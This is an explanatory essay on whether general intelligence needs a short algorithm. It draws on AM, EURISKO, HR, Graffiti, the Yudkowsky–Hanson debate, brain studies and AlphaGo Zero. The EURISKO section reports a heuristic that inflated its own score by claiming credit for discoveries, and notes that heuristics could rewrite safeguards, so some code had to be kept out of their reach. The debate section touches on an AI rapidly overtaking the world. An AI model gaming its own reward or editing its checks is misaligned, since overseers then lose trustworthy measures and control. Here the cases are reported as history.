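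AM next took the square roots, and every one had exactly 2 divisors. The reverse also held in every case AM tried. (The reason is that if a number n has just one divisor d between 1 and itself, then n/d is also such a divisor, so it must equal d, and n = d².) AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the score of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

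AM next examined all the ways of writing a number as a product. It generated 13 conjectures from the case of 12, which can be written as 12, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 or 2 × 2 × 3. Two of the conjectures held for all 26 known examples, and one of these was that every number has a factorisation into primes. AM then found no number with more than one such factorisation. After AM excluded 0 and 1, these two findings together amounted to the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, although AM had only checked them on examples.

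The same steps applied to addition led to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM printed a warning that this would be "cute but useless". One of its rules gave higher ratings to conjectures that linked a concept to the operation it came from, and AM had derived primes from divisors, not addition. Lenat agreed with the warning. But number theorists have worked on Goldbach's conjecture since 1742, and their attempts to prove it have produced methods that they use on other problems. A rule based only on where a concept came from can't predict that kind of value.

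AM also examined the opposite extreme, numbers with unusually many divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no smaller number has more than four. Lenat had never heard of such numbers, but the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long study of them in 1915. Lenat acknowledged that AM found nothing on its own that was new to mathematics.

Some of AM's results depended on the user's intervention. AM defined the numbers that are a sum of two primes in exactly one way, found no pattern and was about to discard them. In a repeat of the session, the user told it to continue, and it found that the odd ones are exactly those that exceed a prime by 2. This follows because an odd number can be the sum of two primes only if one of them is 2. Lenat called the situation an unstable equilibrium because a slight intervention could make AM spend a long time on an idea it would otherwise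 have dropped, and AM could not predict whether that work would be worthwhile.

### How AM stalled

AM's longest run lasted a couple of hours. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), Lenat reported that it defined several hundred concepts, about half of them reasonable, and found hundreds of relationships, most of them trivial. The further it moved from sets into number theory, the more useless its definitions became. It defined numbers that are both odd and even, for example. It also found that 3, 5, 7 is the only run of three primes with gaps of 2, but had no idea why. (One of any three such numbers is divisible by 3.)

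Lenat blamed the heuristics. AM had no rules about twin primes (primes that differ by 2), so it used the rules for more general concepts. It had to go from twin primes to primes, divisors, multiplication, addition and finally the merging of sets before it found any rules, and those contained no common sense about arithmetic. When Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM did well for a while and then stalled in the same way.

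AM also had to decide early which concepts to pursue, but the thesis's opening chapter, *Overview* (1976), acknowledges that people can often tell only in hindsight whether a concept was worthwhile. Lenat later described heuristics as "compiled hindsight", advice that would have got you to your present knowledge faster if you had had it sooner. On this view, one would not expect rules that worked for sets to contain the lessons of number theory, because nobody using them had learned those lessons yet.

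### How much the heuristics explain

Lenat offered evidence that he had not built the discoveries into the rules. Each discovery used more than 30 heuristics, and nearly every heuristic contributed to dozens of discoveries. The ranking of tasks also seems to have mattered. When Lenat made AM alternate between its top-ranked task and a random one, it took twice as long, about what one would expect if the random tasks contributed nothing. AM also gave extra credit to tasks similar to the one it had just finished, which made it look more intelligent to observers but slowed its discoveries.

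The computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984), in an article also called *AM*, used the program as an example of AI research with impressive results but obscure methods. In their introduction, which appears in Partridge (1990), they warn that a researcher's written theory may not match the program that supposedly supports it. Some of AM's published rules relied on phrases such as "structurally similar" without defining them. Lenat had described picking the top task from the agenda as the whole control structure, but some rules depended on what AM had already tried, and the simple published format could not express that dependence.

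Lenat accepted much of the criticism. He said the 243 rules were really about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large, though he maintained that the control structure was as simple as he had claimed. His accounts are also inconsistent. *Example* quotes the rule that made AM prefer unique factorisation to Goldbach's conjecture. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat gives the same preference as an instance of common sense that AM lacked. These problems make it hard to tell how much the written rules contributed, though they don't show that AM failed to find what Lenat said it found.

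Lenat himself later gave a deeper reason for doubt in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), written with John Seely Brown. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language built around lists, and made new concepts by altering those programs. Because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, small changes to a mathematically meaningful program often produced another.

The step from equality to number shows how this works. A Lisp program can compare two lists as follows. If both are empty, they are equal, and if only one is empty, they are not. Otherwise they are equal if

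1. their first items match, and
2. the rest of one list is equal to the rest of the other, which the program checks by running itself again.

Deleting the first condition stops the program from comparing items. It only removes one item from each list at a time and checks that both lists run out together, so it tests whether they have the same length. Deleting the second condition instead leaves a program that only tests whether two lists begin with the same item. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat lists the first result as a good generalisation of equality and the second as a bad one. The same kind of edit produces both, and it can produce something as important as number because of how Lisp represents lists. A person has to recognise which result is important.

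Lenat conceded that any system that generates enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can read as sophisticated mathematics. He still found this property of Lisp interesting and thought it worth looking for other languages that had it. The same issue arose with AIXI, whose behaviour depends on which computer defines the length of a program. AM's rules could be fairly short because Lisp already suited mathematics. It also helped that AM's starting concepts included the bag, a collection that can contain several copies of the same thing. A bag of five identical items is already very close to the number 5. Lenat later wrote that, for this reason, AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance.

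### Why a heuristic needs a context

Lenat concluded from AM's failure that a useful heuristic must specify the situations in which it applies. A program with 100 operations that followed the advice "Compose two operations and study the result" would have 10,000 ordered pairs to study, and each result would add another operation. Lenat called such advice an explosive. AM's version of the rule applied only if both operations had high worth, the results of the first were often suitable inputs for the second, and the two were connected in some further way.

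A heuristic can also be good in one field and harmful in another. Drawing a diagram helps you guess whether a statement in plane geometry is true. In real analysis, the theory behind calculus, a diagram is likely to mislead you, because people draw smooth curves and many of the functions in the subject are not smooth. Testing the statement on a collection of favourite counterexamples works better there. Lenat pictured each heuristic as a curve showing its usefulness across different tasks, with a hump where it helps and a dip below zero where it does harm. Making a heuristic more specific usually makes the hump taller and narrower. Lenat admitted that these curves were a metaphor, and nobody had the data to plot them.

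Advice that worked before can work again only if similar situations call for similar actions. Lenat thought all heuristics rest on this assumption, and that it was often a useful fiction. The assumption fails at the boundaries between fields, or when someone invents a new instrument or proves a surprising theorem. People then need new heuristics.

One attempt to shorten AM's list of heuristics supports both sides of the argument over whether general intelligence has a short algorithm. Lenat, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe found that they could replace the 243 heuristics with fewer than fifty, because many specific rules were no more powerful than the general ones above them. But they had to keep most of the very specific rules that used the terms of a particular field. Lenat expected the same pattern among all useful heuristics, with a few general methods at the top, such as generating and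 testing possibilities, and hundreds of narrower rules only one level down.

This puts Lenat somewhere between the compact and ensemble views. He thought competence in any field takes a large body of knowledge specific to that field. He also hoped one procedure could produce all of that knowledge, since heuristics are a subject like any other and a program might discover new ones the way AM discovered primes.

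### EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules

Lenat built EURISKO to test this idea. It stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so any heuristic could examine, alter or create others. At first this hardly ever worked, because altering the Lisp program for a heuristic almost always produced nonsense, whereas altering one for a mathematical operation often produced another sensible operation. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), he therefore had to design a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of small slots, such as a quick test of relevance, a slower test, and the conjectures to propose. EURISKO could then change one slot at a time, with some chance of improving the heuristic.

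In one run, to generalise a successful heuristic, EURISKO changed "and" to "or" in its quick test of relevance. The new version passed the quick test more often but was relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One surviving rule forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, and EURISKO then simulated battles between different fleets, compared the winners with the losers, and turned the differences into design rules. Most human players entered about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships,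 most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missiles. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

EURISKO won largely by exploiting loopholes. A hit on the crew, for instance, reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat said such findings had little application to real naval design. He also estimated that he deserved 60 per cent of the credit for the win. Over 1,300 hours of computing, he reviewed the results about every twelve hours, removing heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked.

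In chip design, EURISKO found a simple three-dimensional device that performs two logical operations at once. It did much less well in mathematics, even though it had a better start than AM, with fifty heuristics that covered most of AM's 243. In about 500 hours, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat reports that people who inspected them agreed. The 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics. One was that if you will use a function's inverse even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, which was the kind of heuristic AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that too many great minds had already searched elementary mathematics, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

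The contrast between the war game and mathematics fits the distinction between a method and a success criterion. The game came with a criterion, since one of the two fleets wins, and EURISKO could run as many battles as it had time for. In mathematics it had to rely on its own scores, and these were open to abuse. One heuristic soon reached nearly the highest possible worth. When Lenat investigated, he found that it simply added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Because the heuristics could rewrite almost any part of the program, including any safeguard, he had to put some code where they could not change it. (Another heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the program had created. It was itself among the first to go.)

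The record is also evidence against very general methods. EURISKO included the handful of methods at the top of Lenat's hierarchy, but few of them ever produced a useful result. Giving the program a specific heuristic for each new situation was usually more efficient.

### From heuristics to common knowledge

Lenat had already concluded from earlier work that "the power lies in the knowledge, not in the inference engine". EURISKO gave him more reason to think so, since someone had to type in many concepts for every new field before the program could start. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. He hoped eventually to connect it to EURISKO, so that it would not start each subject with almost no knowledge. Hanson later used Cyc as evidence in his debate with Yudkowsky.

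Yudkowsky said in the same debate, in 2008, that EURISKO was in one sense more fully self-improving than either human beings or natural selection, because its heuristics could change the heuristics that made the changes. Even so, its progress stalled because each improvement led to too few others. This did not surprise Yudkowsky, since EURISKO made its changes by following simple rules or by trial and error, with nothing like a human programmer's understanding of what it was changing. If he is right, we can learn little from EURISKO's failure about what a more intelligent program could do with the same freedom, but EURISKO also provides no positive evidence for a short procedure that keeps improving itself.

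### HR and Graffiti

Later programs used far fewer rules than AM. Simon Colton's HR, written in the late 1990s and named after Hardy and Ramanujan, built new concepts from old ones with about ten general operations, such as counting, negating or combining two definitions. Starting from "a divides b", HR could count a number's divisors and then define the numbers for which this count is itself a divisor, such as 9, which has three divisors and is divisible by 3. HR also produced the conjecture that every odd number of this kind is a perfect square. This is true because an odd number has only odd divisors, so the count, being one of them, must be odd. Divisors come in pairs, d and n/d, so the count is odd only if some d equals n/d, which makes n a square.

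HR found a type of number that Colton did not know and that was worth a short paper, but two mathematicians had already defined it in 1990. HR chose which concepts to develop using hand-written measures of qualities such as simplicity and novelty. Measures learned from data have since outperformed them.

Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz developed at the University of Houston from the mid-1980s, had more influence on working mathematicians. It dealt mainly with graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, and proposed inequalities between numbers that describe them. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points is never more than the size of the largest group of points with no lines between them. In a chain of four points, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the largest such group has two points. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

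Fajtlowicz eventually gave Graffiti a test for which inequalities to keep. A new inequality had to hold for every graph in the program's collection, and for at least one of them it had to give a tighter limit than all the inequalities already on the list. This test can be written in two lines, and it filters out a great deal of trivia without anyone reading the output. It is the best evidence from these programs that a short rule can capture part of what mathematicians find interesting. But it works because Fajtlowicz had chosen quantities that graph theorists already wanted limits on. The test cannot identify other quantities worth defining, which is the problem Lenat had set out to solve with AM.

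## The human brain and the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Lenat's programs stalled when they ran out of knowledge about a subject, but people can usually go and learn more. The human brain is the clearest example we have of general intelligence, and both sides have claimed it as evidence. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. They argued on a shared blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. The answer depends partly on whether only a few insights separate a weak thinking machine from a strong one, and both men looked to human evolution for evidence.

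### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky has made the argument in pieces over many years. Put together, it goes as follows:

1. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA, and their ancestors separated about five million years ago. Their brains have almost the same areas, although the human brain is three or four times as large.
2. Five million years is too short a time for evolution to build much complicated new machinery, so whatever humans gained must be fairly small.
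3. The human genome is too small to hold detailed knowledge of modern subjects.
4. Natural selection could not have put such knowledge there anyway, because nobody's distant ancestors survived by being good at physics or chemistry.
5. Yet people can learn all these subjects, and chimpanzees can't.
6. The subjects must therefore have something in common beneath the surface, and humans must have inherited a compact general ability to deal with it.

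*General intelligence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the last step with an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain and sees little in common between fighting with a spear and working at a forge. A modern reader who has heard of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, can see that both require correcting your movements as you make them, so a better cerebellum would improve both skills. The example is deliberately simple. The page concludes that humans have some set of new methods, improved old methods and larger brains, and that nobody knows how many such things there are, which is a more cautious claim than "one algorithm".

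The same page includes an argument that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. Learning about the cerebellum reveals a likeness that the Greek couldn't see, so we should expect to find more likenesses as we learn more. However, some discoveries about the brain reveal differences instead. Recognising a face and recognising a teapot feel like the same kind of task, but they depend partly on different brain regions.

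### How much fits in a genome

Human DNA has about three billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. According to *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky thought at least 90 per cent of this was junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body, and he remarked that the brain is not very complicated next to Windows Vista. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil started from 800 megabytes, removed the repetitions and was left with 23 megabytes.

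Readers of the transcript objected to the word "junk", because some DNA that doesn't code for proteins controls when genes are active. One reader replied that a comparison with mice shows that natural selection preserves at least 5 per cent of the human genome, which would be about 38 megabytes. Another suggested a better test than usefulness, which is whether a random sequence of the same length would do just as well. If it would, the original sequence adds almost no information, even if the cell needs something there. Others pointed out that DNA can't build a brain without the machinery of a living cell, but chimpanzee cells have much the same machinery, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

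The third step holds on any of these estimates. Kurzweil estimates that the brain has 100 trillion connections. It takes 37 bits to identify one neuron among 100 billion, so a list of where every connection goes would fill about 460 trillion bytes, about six million times Yudkowsky's 75 megabytes. The genome can hold rules for growing connections, but the details must come from chance and experience. An adult brain therefore contains far more information than its genome, much as the thirty-line translation program ends up with a dictionary of several megabytes.

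Seventy-five megabytes is small compared with a brain, but at 40 characters a line it is nearly two million lines of computer code. Even the part that is new in humans could be long. If 5 per cent of the working DNA differs between the species, and half of the changes happened on the human side, the human changes come to nearly two megabytes, or about 47,000 lines. This estimate is probably too high, because selection keeps working DNA from changing much and many of the changes have no effect, but it is still far more than a few pages.

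The percentage is also uncertain. Yoo and colleagues, who published complete genomes of the great apes in 2025, found that more than a tenth of the sequence doesn't line up neatly between species, although much of that is repetitive. And length is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. One reader of the transcript argued that a megabyte with a thousand deep insights would be much harder to comprehend than a vast parts list with only ten.

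The second step has a different weakness. It limits what evolution added to the ape brain but not what was there already. In symbols,

K(plan of a human brain) ≤ K(plan of an ape brain) + K(changes) + a small overhead,

and the argument shows only that K(changes) is small. If the ape brain is a large collection of special devices, then the human brain could be the same collection with a few additions. The changes might not even include a new method. A few mutations that let brain cells go on dividing for longer could enlarge many existing parts at once. In 2011, Yudkowsky called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake", which leaves open how complicated the cake is.

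### Yudkowsky's position in 2002

Yudkowsky had earlier put much more weight on the cake. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He called the search for a single essence of intelligence "physics envy" and thought it was central to AI's past failures. Physicists win prizes for finding a simple layer underneath complicated events, he argued, but AI researchers already know that their bottom layer is ones and zeroes. Knowing this gives them little help in building intelligence, just as knowing about atoms gives someone little help in building a bicycle.

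He proposed that a mind is a supersystem, a set of parts that depend on one another and are mostly specialised for jobs inside the system. A heart, for example, is specialised for supplying oxygen, not for running down prey. If you remove it, the whole body stops working. A mind like this is not compact in DragonGod's sense, since it has many distinct parts. It is not quite an ensemble either, because most of the parts can't solve any outside problem by themselves.

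Yudkowsky still held much of this view in 2011. He thought the brain had several major systems that did particular tasks and cooperated. He again used the example of the heart, saying that we have one big heart and not a hundred little ones. He guessed that building a mind would take about ten more major insights and "definitely not one", so he did not believe in a single master algorithm.

Yudkowsky did change his mind about how complex intelligence is. In 2002 he advised AI researchers to assume that the problem was always harder and deeper than it looked. By 2011 he thought that it was deeply confusing but that the answer was "probably not very complicated in an absolute sense". Both times he cited the fact that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has 52 distinct areas on each side. In 2002 he included this in his description of how complex intelligence is, and in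 2011 he gave it as a reason to think that the brain "just doesn't really look all that complicated". The number by itself doesn't favour either reading, because the complexity also depends on how different the areas are from one another.

### Hanson on architecture and content

Hanson distinguished a mind's architecture, the general design with which it thinks and learns, from its content, the large body of particular knowledge and skill it has built up. He expected superintelligent machines to exist one day, but thought most of their ability would come from content and computing power, and only a little from new architecture.

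Hanson's main analogy was a city. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organised the place, but nobody expects a genius to discover the theory of cities and build one that is suddenly far better than all the others. Cities work because people have got thousands of details right. Hanson thought minds were the same, with so many parts adapted to one another that nobody could know enough to redesign the whole. He said that "intelligence", like "betterness", was a name for a wide range of things we care about. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular kind of work.

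Hanson also cited economic studies of innovation, which find that most of the value comes from many small improvements, and that the rarer, broader ones need many small improvements to support them. Since intelligence covers nearly every mental task, he thought one insight was unlikely to improve all of it. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but the studies covered technologies that people invented with the brains they already had. Yudkowsky objected to extending the pattern to a change in the thinker itself.

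Part of the disagreement was about words. Hanson granted that a head could in principle be vastly more powerful than Yudkowsky's, and said he would call most of the extra material content, where Yudkowsky might call it architecture. He thought that if the material came in a million little pieces, architecture was really a kind of content. His "content" therefore covers both things a mind has learned and small methods that someone built into it, and only the built-in methods would make the learning rule longer.

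### What culture can explain

Hanson agreed that something had changed in humans, and thought it was that they became able to pass on what they knew. Language let our ancestors describe techniques precisely, and free hands and wide territories gave them more uses for techniques. Knowledge could then accumulate in a society instead of in the genes. On this account, people can do physics because thousands of generations have left them the tools for it. Hanson believed that ordinary humans with our accumulated culture would outcompete humans who had a better brain design but were left alone in a forest.

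He added that culture brings little benefit until it passes a threshold. To see how this could happen, suppose each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fixed share of the skills it has. If it passes on half, the number of skills levels off at two. At 90 per cent it levels off at ten, and at 99 per cent at a hundred, though the inventors are equally clever in all three cases. A modest improvement in copying could therefore produce a large difference between two species, which makes what people achieve weaker evidence of how well each brain thinks.

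Yudkowsky's counterexample was Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who grew up among researchers and picked up human symbols while they were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi had access to human culture from infancy and learned remarkable things, but he did not become a scientist. Hanson suggested that apes contribute so little to human society mainly because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. That might explain why we don't employ chimpanzees in simple jobs, but it doesn't explain why none of them has learned algebra.

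Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a human child can absorb it and an ape mostly can't. In a set of lecture slides, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador presents a bolder version of Hanson's view, in which animals learn about as well as people do but people have "better priors, acquired through cultural transmission". A prior is what a learner expects before it sees new evidence. As an example of an inborn difference, Zador contrasts Koko, a gorilla who learned a thousand signs but no syntax, with humans, who all have language areas in much the same places. If he is right, humans gained a special mechanism for language, which let them learn what everyone else knew. The mechanism could be small and still have very general effects. This is close to what Yudkowsky's argument requires, except that the mechanism would be specialized for one task.

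By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from smarter individuals and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge. *New report*, his outline of a longer paper on the speed of AI progress, lists this as a problem to investigate. Hanson thought the important question was how many more such gains remain. He thought a machine could overtake the world from a basement only if there were a whole series of them, while Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough.

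### The exchange over Cyc

Cyc, Lenat's project to write down common sense by hand, was the closest thing to a direct test of the idea that content matters most. In his post "I Heart Cyc", Hanson argued that anyone who admired EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that programs need a lot of knowledge before they can learn well on their own. Hanson also made a testable prediction that serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot matters as much as Lenat believed.

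Yudkowsky replied that Cyc had almost no knowledge to import. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue could still play chess, because its play doesn't depend on the names of the pieces. Cyc might store the fact that Bob works as an engineer by linking "Bob" to "engineer" with "works-as". After the change, the entry would link G17 to G92 with G4, and Cyc has no eyes, hands or experience to connect these labels with people or jobs. Yudkowsky compared storing facts this way to training a chimpanzee to hold up three signs that read "Paris", "is capital of" and "France".

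Hanson objected that the test was unfair, because you couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word you heard with a random label. He also pointed out that computers already did many things nobody could train a chimpanzee to do, so researchers should pursue whatever weak abilities were most likely to lead to stronger ones. The relabeling objection shows that the test is too strict as a definition of knowledge. But a person in that position could start to learn the new labels from how people used them, and Cyc had no comparable way to recover.

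*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares both men's predictions with what had happened about fifteen years later. Cyc had grown to about 25 million stored statements, but no leading AI system needed them. The review judges this clearly in Yudkowsky's favor. Hanson had already partly retreated by 2011, when he conceded that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong format.

Hanson does better on several other questions in the review. He expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread from one project to another, and he gave more weight to computing power. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. The progress that followed needed rapidly growing amounts of hardware. This counts against the idea that researchers lacked only a few insights, although someone could still discover a method that needs much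 less computing power.

The reviewer finds the predictions about whether content or architecture matters more too vague to settle. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, as support for his view. Language models, however, depend on huge amounts of human writing, as Hanson might have expected. One commenter thought Yudkowsky did better on how general a single AI design could be and Hanson on computing power and investment.

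Cyc is weak evidence about the length of the learning rule. Its failure suggests that a large store of statements won't produce intelligence without something that can learn. It doesn't show that the learner has to be simple, or that a good learner could do without a large store of content.

### One cortex, many specialised regions

The best anatomical evidence for a short learning rule is that the cortex looks much the same all over. Most of it has six layers, and each layer has similar kinds of cell from one region to the next. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every region carries out the same basic procedure, and that regions do different jobs because they have different connections.

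Experiments on rewired brains support him. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the region that normally handles hearing. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use the region to see. Similarly, DragonGod notes in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* that the visual cortex of people blind from birth takes on other work, such as reading braille or hearing words. Disrupting the region briefly with a magnetic pulse makes blind readers misread braille, which shows that it contributes to their reading.

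DragonGod nevertheless concludes that the human brain is closer to an ensemble, mainly because of how it handles faces. Damage to a particular region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart (prosopagnosia) but still able to recognise objects. Very rarely, the reverse happens. If a single general system recognised everything, it would be hard to explain how a person could lose either ability and keep the other.

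The face system also becomes more specialised with age, which psychologists call perceptual narrowing. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In one set of studies, white babies recognised faces from four ethnic groups at three months, only white and Chinese faces at six months, and only white faces at nine months. DragonGod takes this as strong evidence against general methods of perception, since a fully general method would not narrow.

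That conclusion is too strong. Narrowing shows that the finished skill is specific, but also that it comes from experience. If the translation program were trained only on cookery books, it would translate cookery books well and legal texts poorly, but its thirty lines would be the same as before. Macaques raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face regions. Adults also find it harder than children to recover from damage to the face region, as one would expect if the specialisation builds up over time.

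There is better evidence, from two studies Zador cites, that the brain starts out with some specialisation. Murty and colleagues (2020) gave people who had been blind from birth models of faces to feel. Touching them activated the brain region that usually responds to faces. Reading is an even more useful case, because people invented writing only about five thousand years ago. Literate adults have a small region for recognising written words, in nearly the same place in everyone. Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children before they could read and again three years later. The brain connections in the first scan predicted where the word region would develop.

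The brain's reading region can't have evolved for reading, so a more general process must have produced it. But inherited connections influence which part of the cortex learns which job. These results fit a common learning procedure combined with a good deal of inherited layout. The cortex is also only part of the brain, so even if Mountcastle was right, a full description of how people learn would have to include the cerebellum, the systems for memory and motivation, and the connections between them.

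### A toolbox instead of one module per job

Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the debate didn't find this remark, but the remark sums up the evolutionary argument well.

This is a good objection to the view that the brain has one module for each job, but specialised parts could also be combined to do new jobs. A carpenter can use the same saw, plane and drill to make a chair or a boat, including a kind of boat that nobody had thought of when the tools were invented. Similarly, designing a car might draw on separate abilities to picture shapes, judge sizes, remember past failures and plan a series of steps. With a hundred such abilities, there are about 75 million ways to choose five. Most of these combinations will be useless, but if a few happened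 to work for chemistry, people could do chemistry without having evolved specifically for it.

The toolbox explains the fourth and fifth steps of Yudkowsky's argument about as well as a single general method does. It can explain why people can do chemistry even though their ancestors didn't, and why humans are better than chimpanzees at so many things at once, since a few improved tools would help with many jobs. It also fits how engineers work, since most useful software combines many existing pieces of code that each handle a small part of the problem.

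Hanson has compared a brain with spare tools to a single-celled organism that makes many more enzymes than it needs at any one time. Making the extra enzymes takes a lot of resources, but they let the organism live on new foods by combining reactions in new ways. Such a brain could likewise find several ways to do the same task and often work around damage.

The face region may be a tool of this sort. In a 2002 paper, Yudkowsky mentions a proposal, based on which abilities patients lose together, that the region also helps people acquire very fine visual expertise in other subjects. If so, its job is closer to telling apart things that look almost the same, which would help a birdwatcher or someone examining X-rays. It would also be more like a specialized tool than a part the whole brain depends on, because a person who loses it can still do most other things.

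In the toolbox view, something must still choose the tools and learn to combine them. Hanson's version includes some simple, general ways of searching for good combinations, so it has a short general procedure as well as a long list of tools. The remaining disagreement is about how much each contributes to intelligence. If the search contributes most, a machine with the same procedure and very few tools should still learn a great deal, but if the tools matter more, it should get stuck early, as EURISKO did in mathematics. Programmers can test this by varying how much they build into a machine before it starts to learn, whereas nobody can remove the inherited tools from a human brain.

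## AlphaGo Zero, one learning method and no human games

DeepMind ran a test of this kind with Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround the most territory. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating human experts, and it used features of the game that programmers had picked by hand. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without seeing any human games, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

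### How the method works

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in the position and the last few moves and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible next move, and a number from −1 to 1 that predicts whether the player to move will lose or win. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the first games are nonsense. The program then repeats three steps:

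1. Before each move, it explores 1,600 possible continuations and uses them to improve on the network's move probabilities.
2. It plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
3. It adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards those from the search and its prediction moves towards the actual result.

The exploration in the first step is called tree search. At each position along a continuation, the program follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average predicted result of the continuations it has already tried through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the search tries them. When the program reaches a new position,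 it uses the network to evaluate the position and includes the result in the averages of the moves that led there.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent, B 10 per cent and C 30 per cent. The search starts with A but finds a strong reply, so A's average falls and the search turns to the others. If it tries B 1,200 times, A 320 times and C 80 times, the improved probabilities are 75 per cent for B, 20 per cent for A and 5 per cent for C.

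The third step reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the network was:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it.
- πₐ is the search's probability for move a, and pₐ is the network's.
- θ stands for all the adjustable numbers and ‖θ‖² for the sum of their squares. Multiplied by a small constant c, this term discourages extreme values, which helps to stop the network from merely memorising its games.

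If the network predicted 0.5 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25. In the example with three moves, the second term is about 1.89, and it would fall to 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The second term is the same logarithmic score under which a weather forecaster can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The search looks further ahead than the network, so its choices are usually better. The network learns to make the same choices without searching, which gives the next search a better starting point. The only outside information the program gets about good play is who won each game.

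### Results in Go

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and used hand-made features, so the match is fairly good evidence that human knowledge was unnecessary. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human players. The imitating network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

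AlphaGo Zero played these matches on a single machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. Training took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million training games would have taken about 12 years to play one after another. Training finished in three days, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once.

The learning rule fits in a few pages, but the networks it trained are much larger. The smaller one has 20 blocks of two layers, and each layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 adjustable numbers, for a total of about 24 million. The finished player also depends heavily on search. The larger network scored 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it, and a lead of 200 points on that scale means winning about three games in four.

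### Chess, shogi and games with unknown rules

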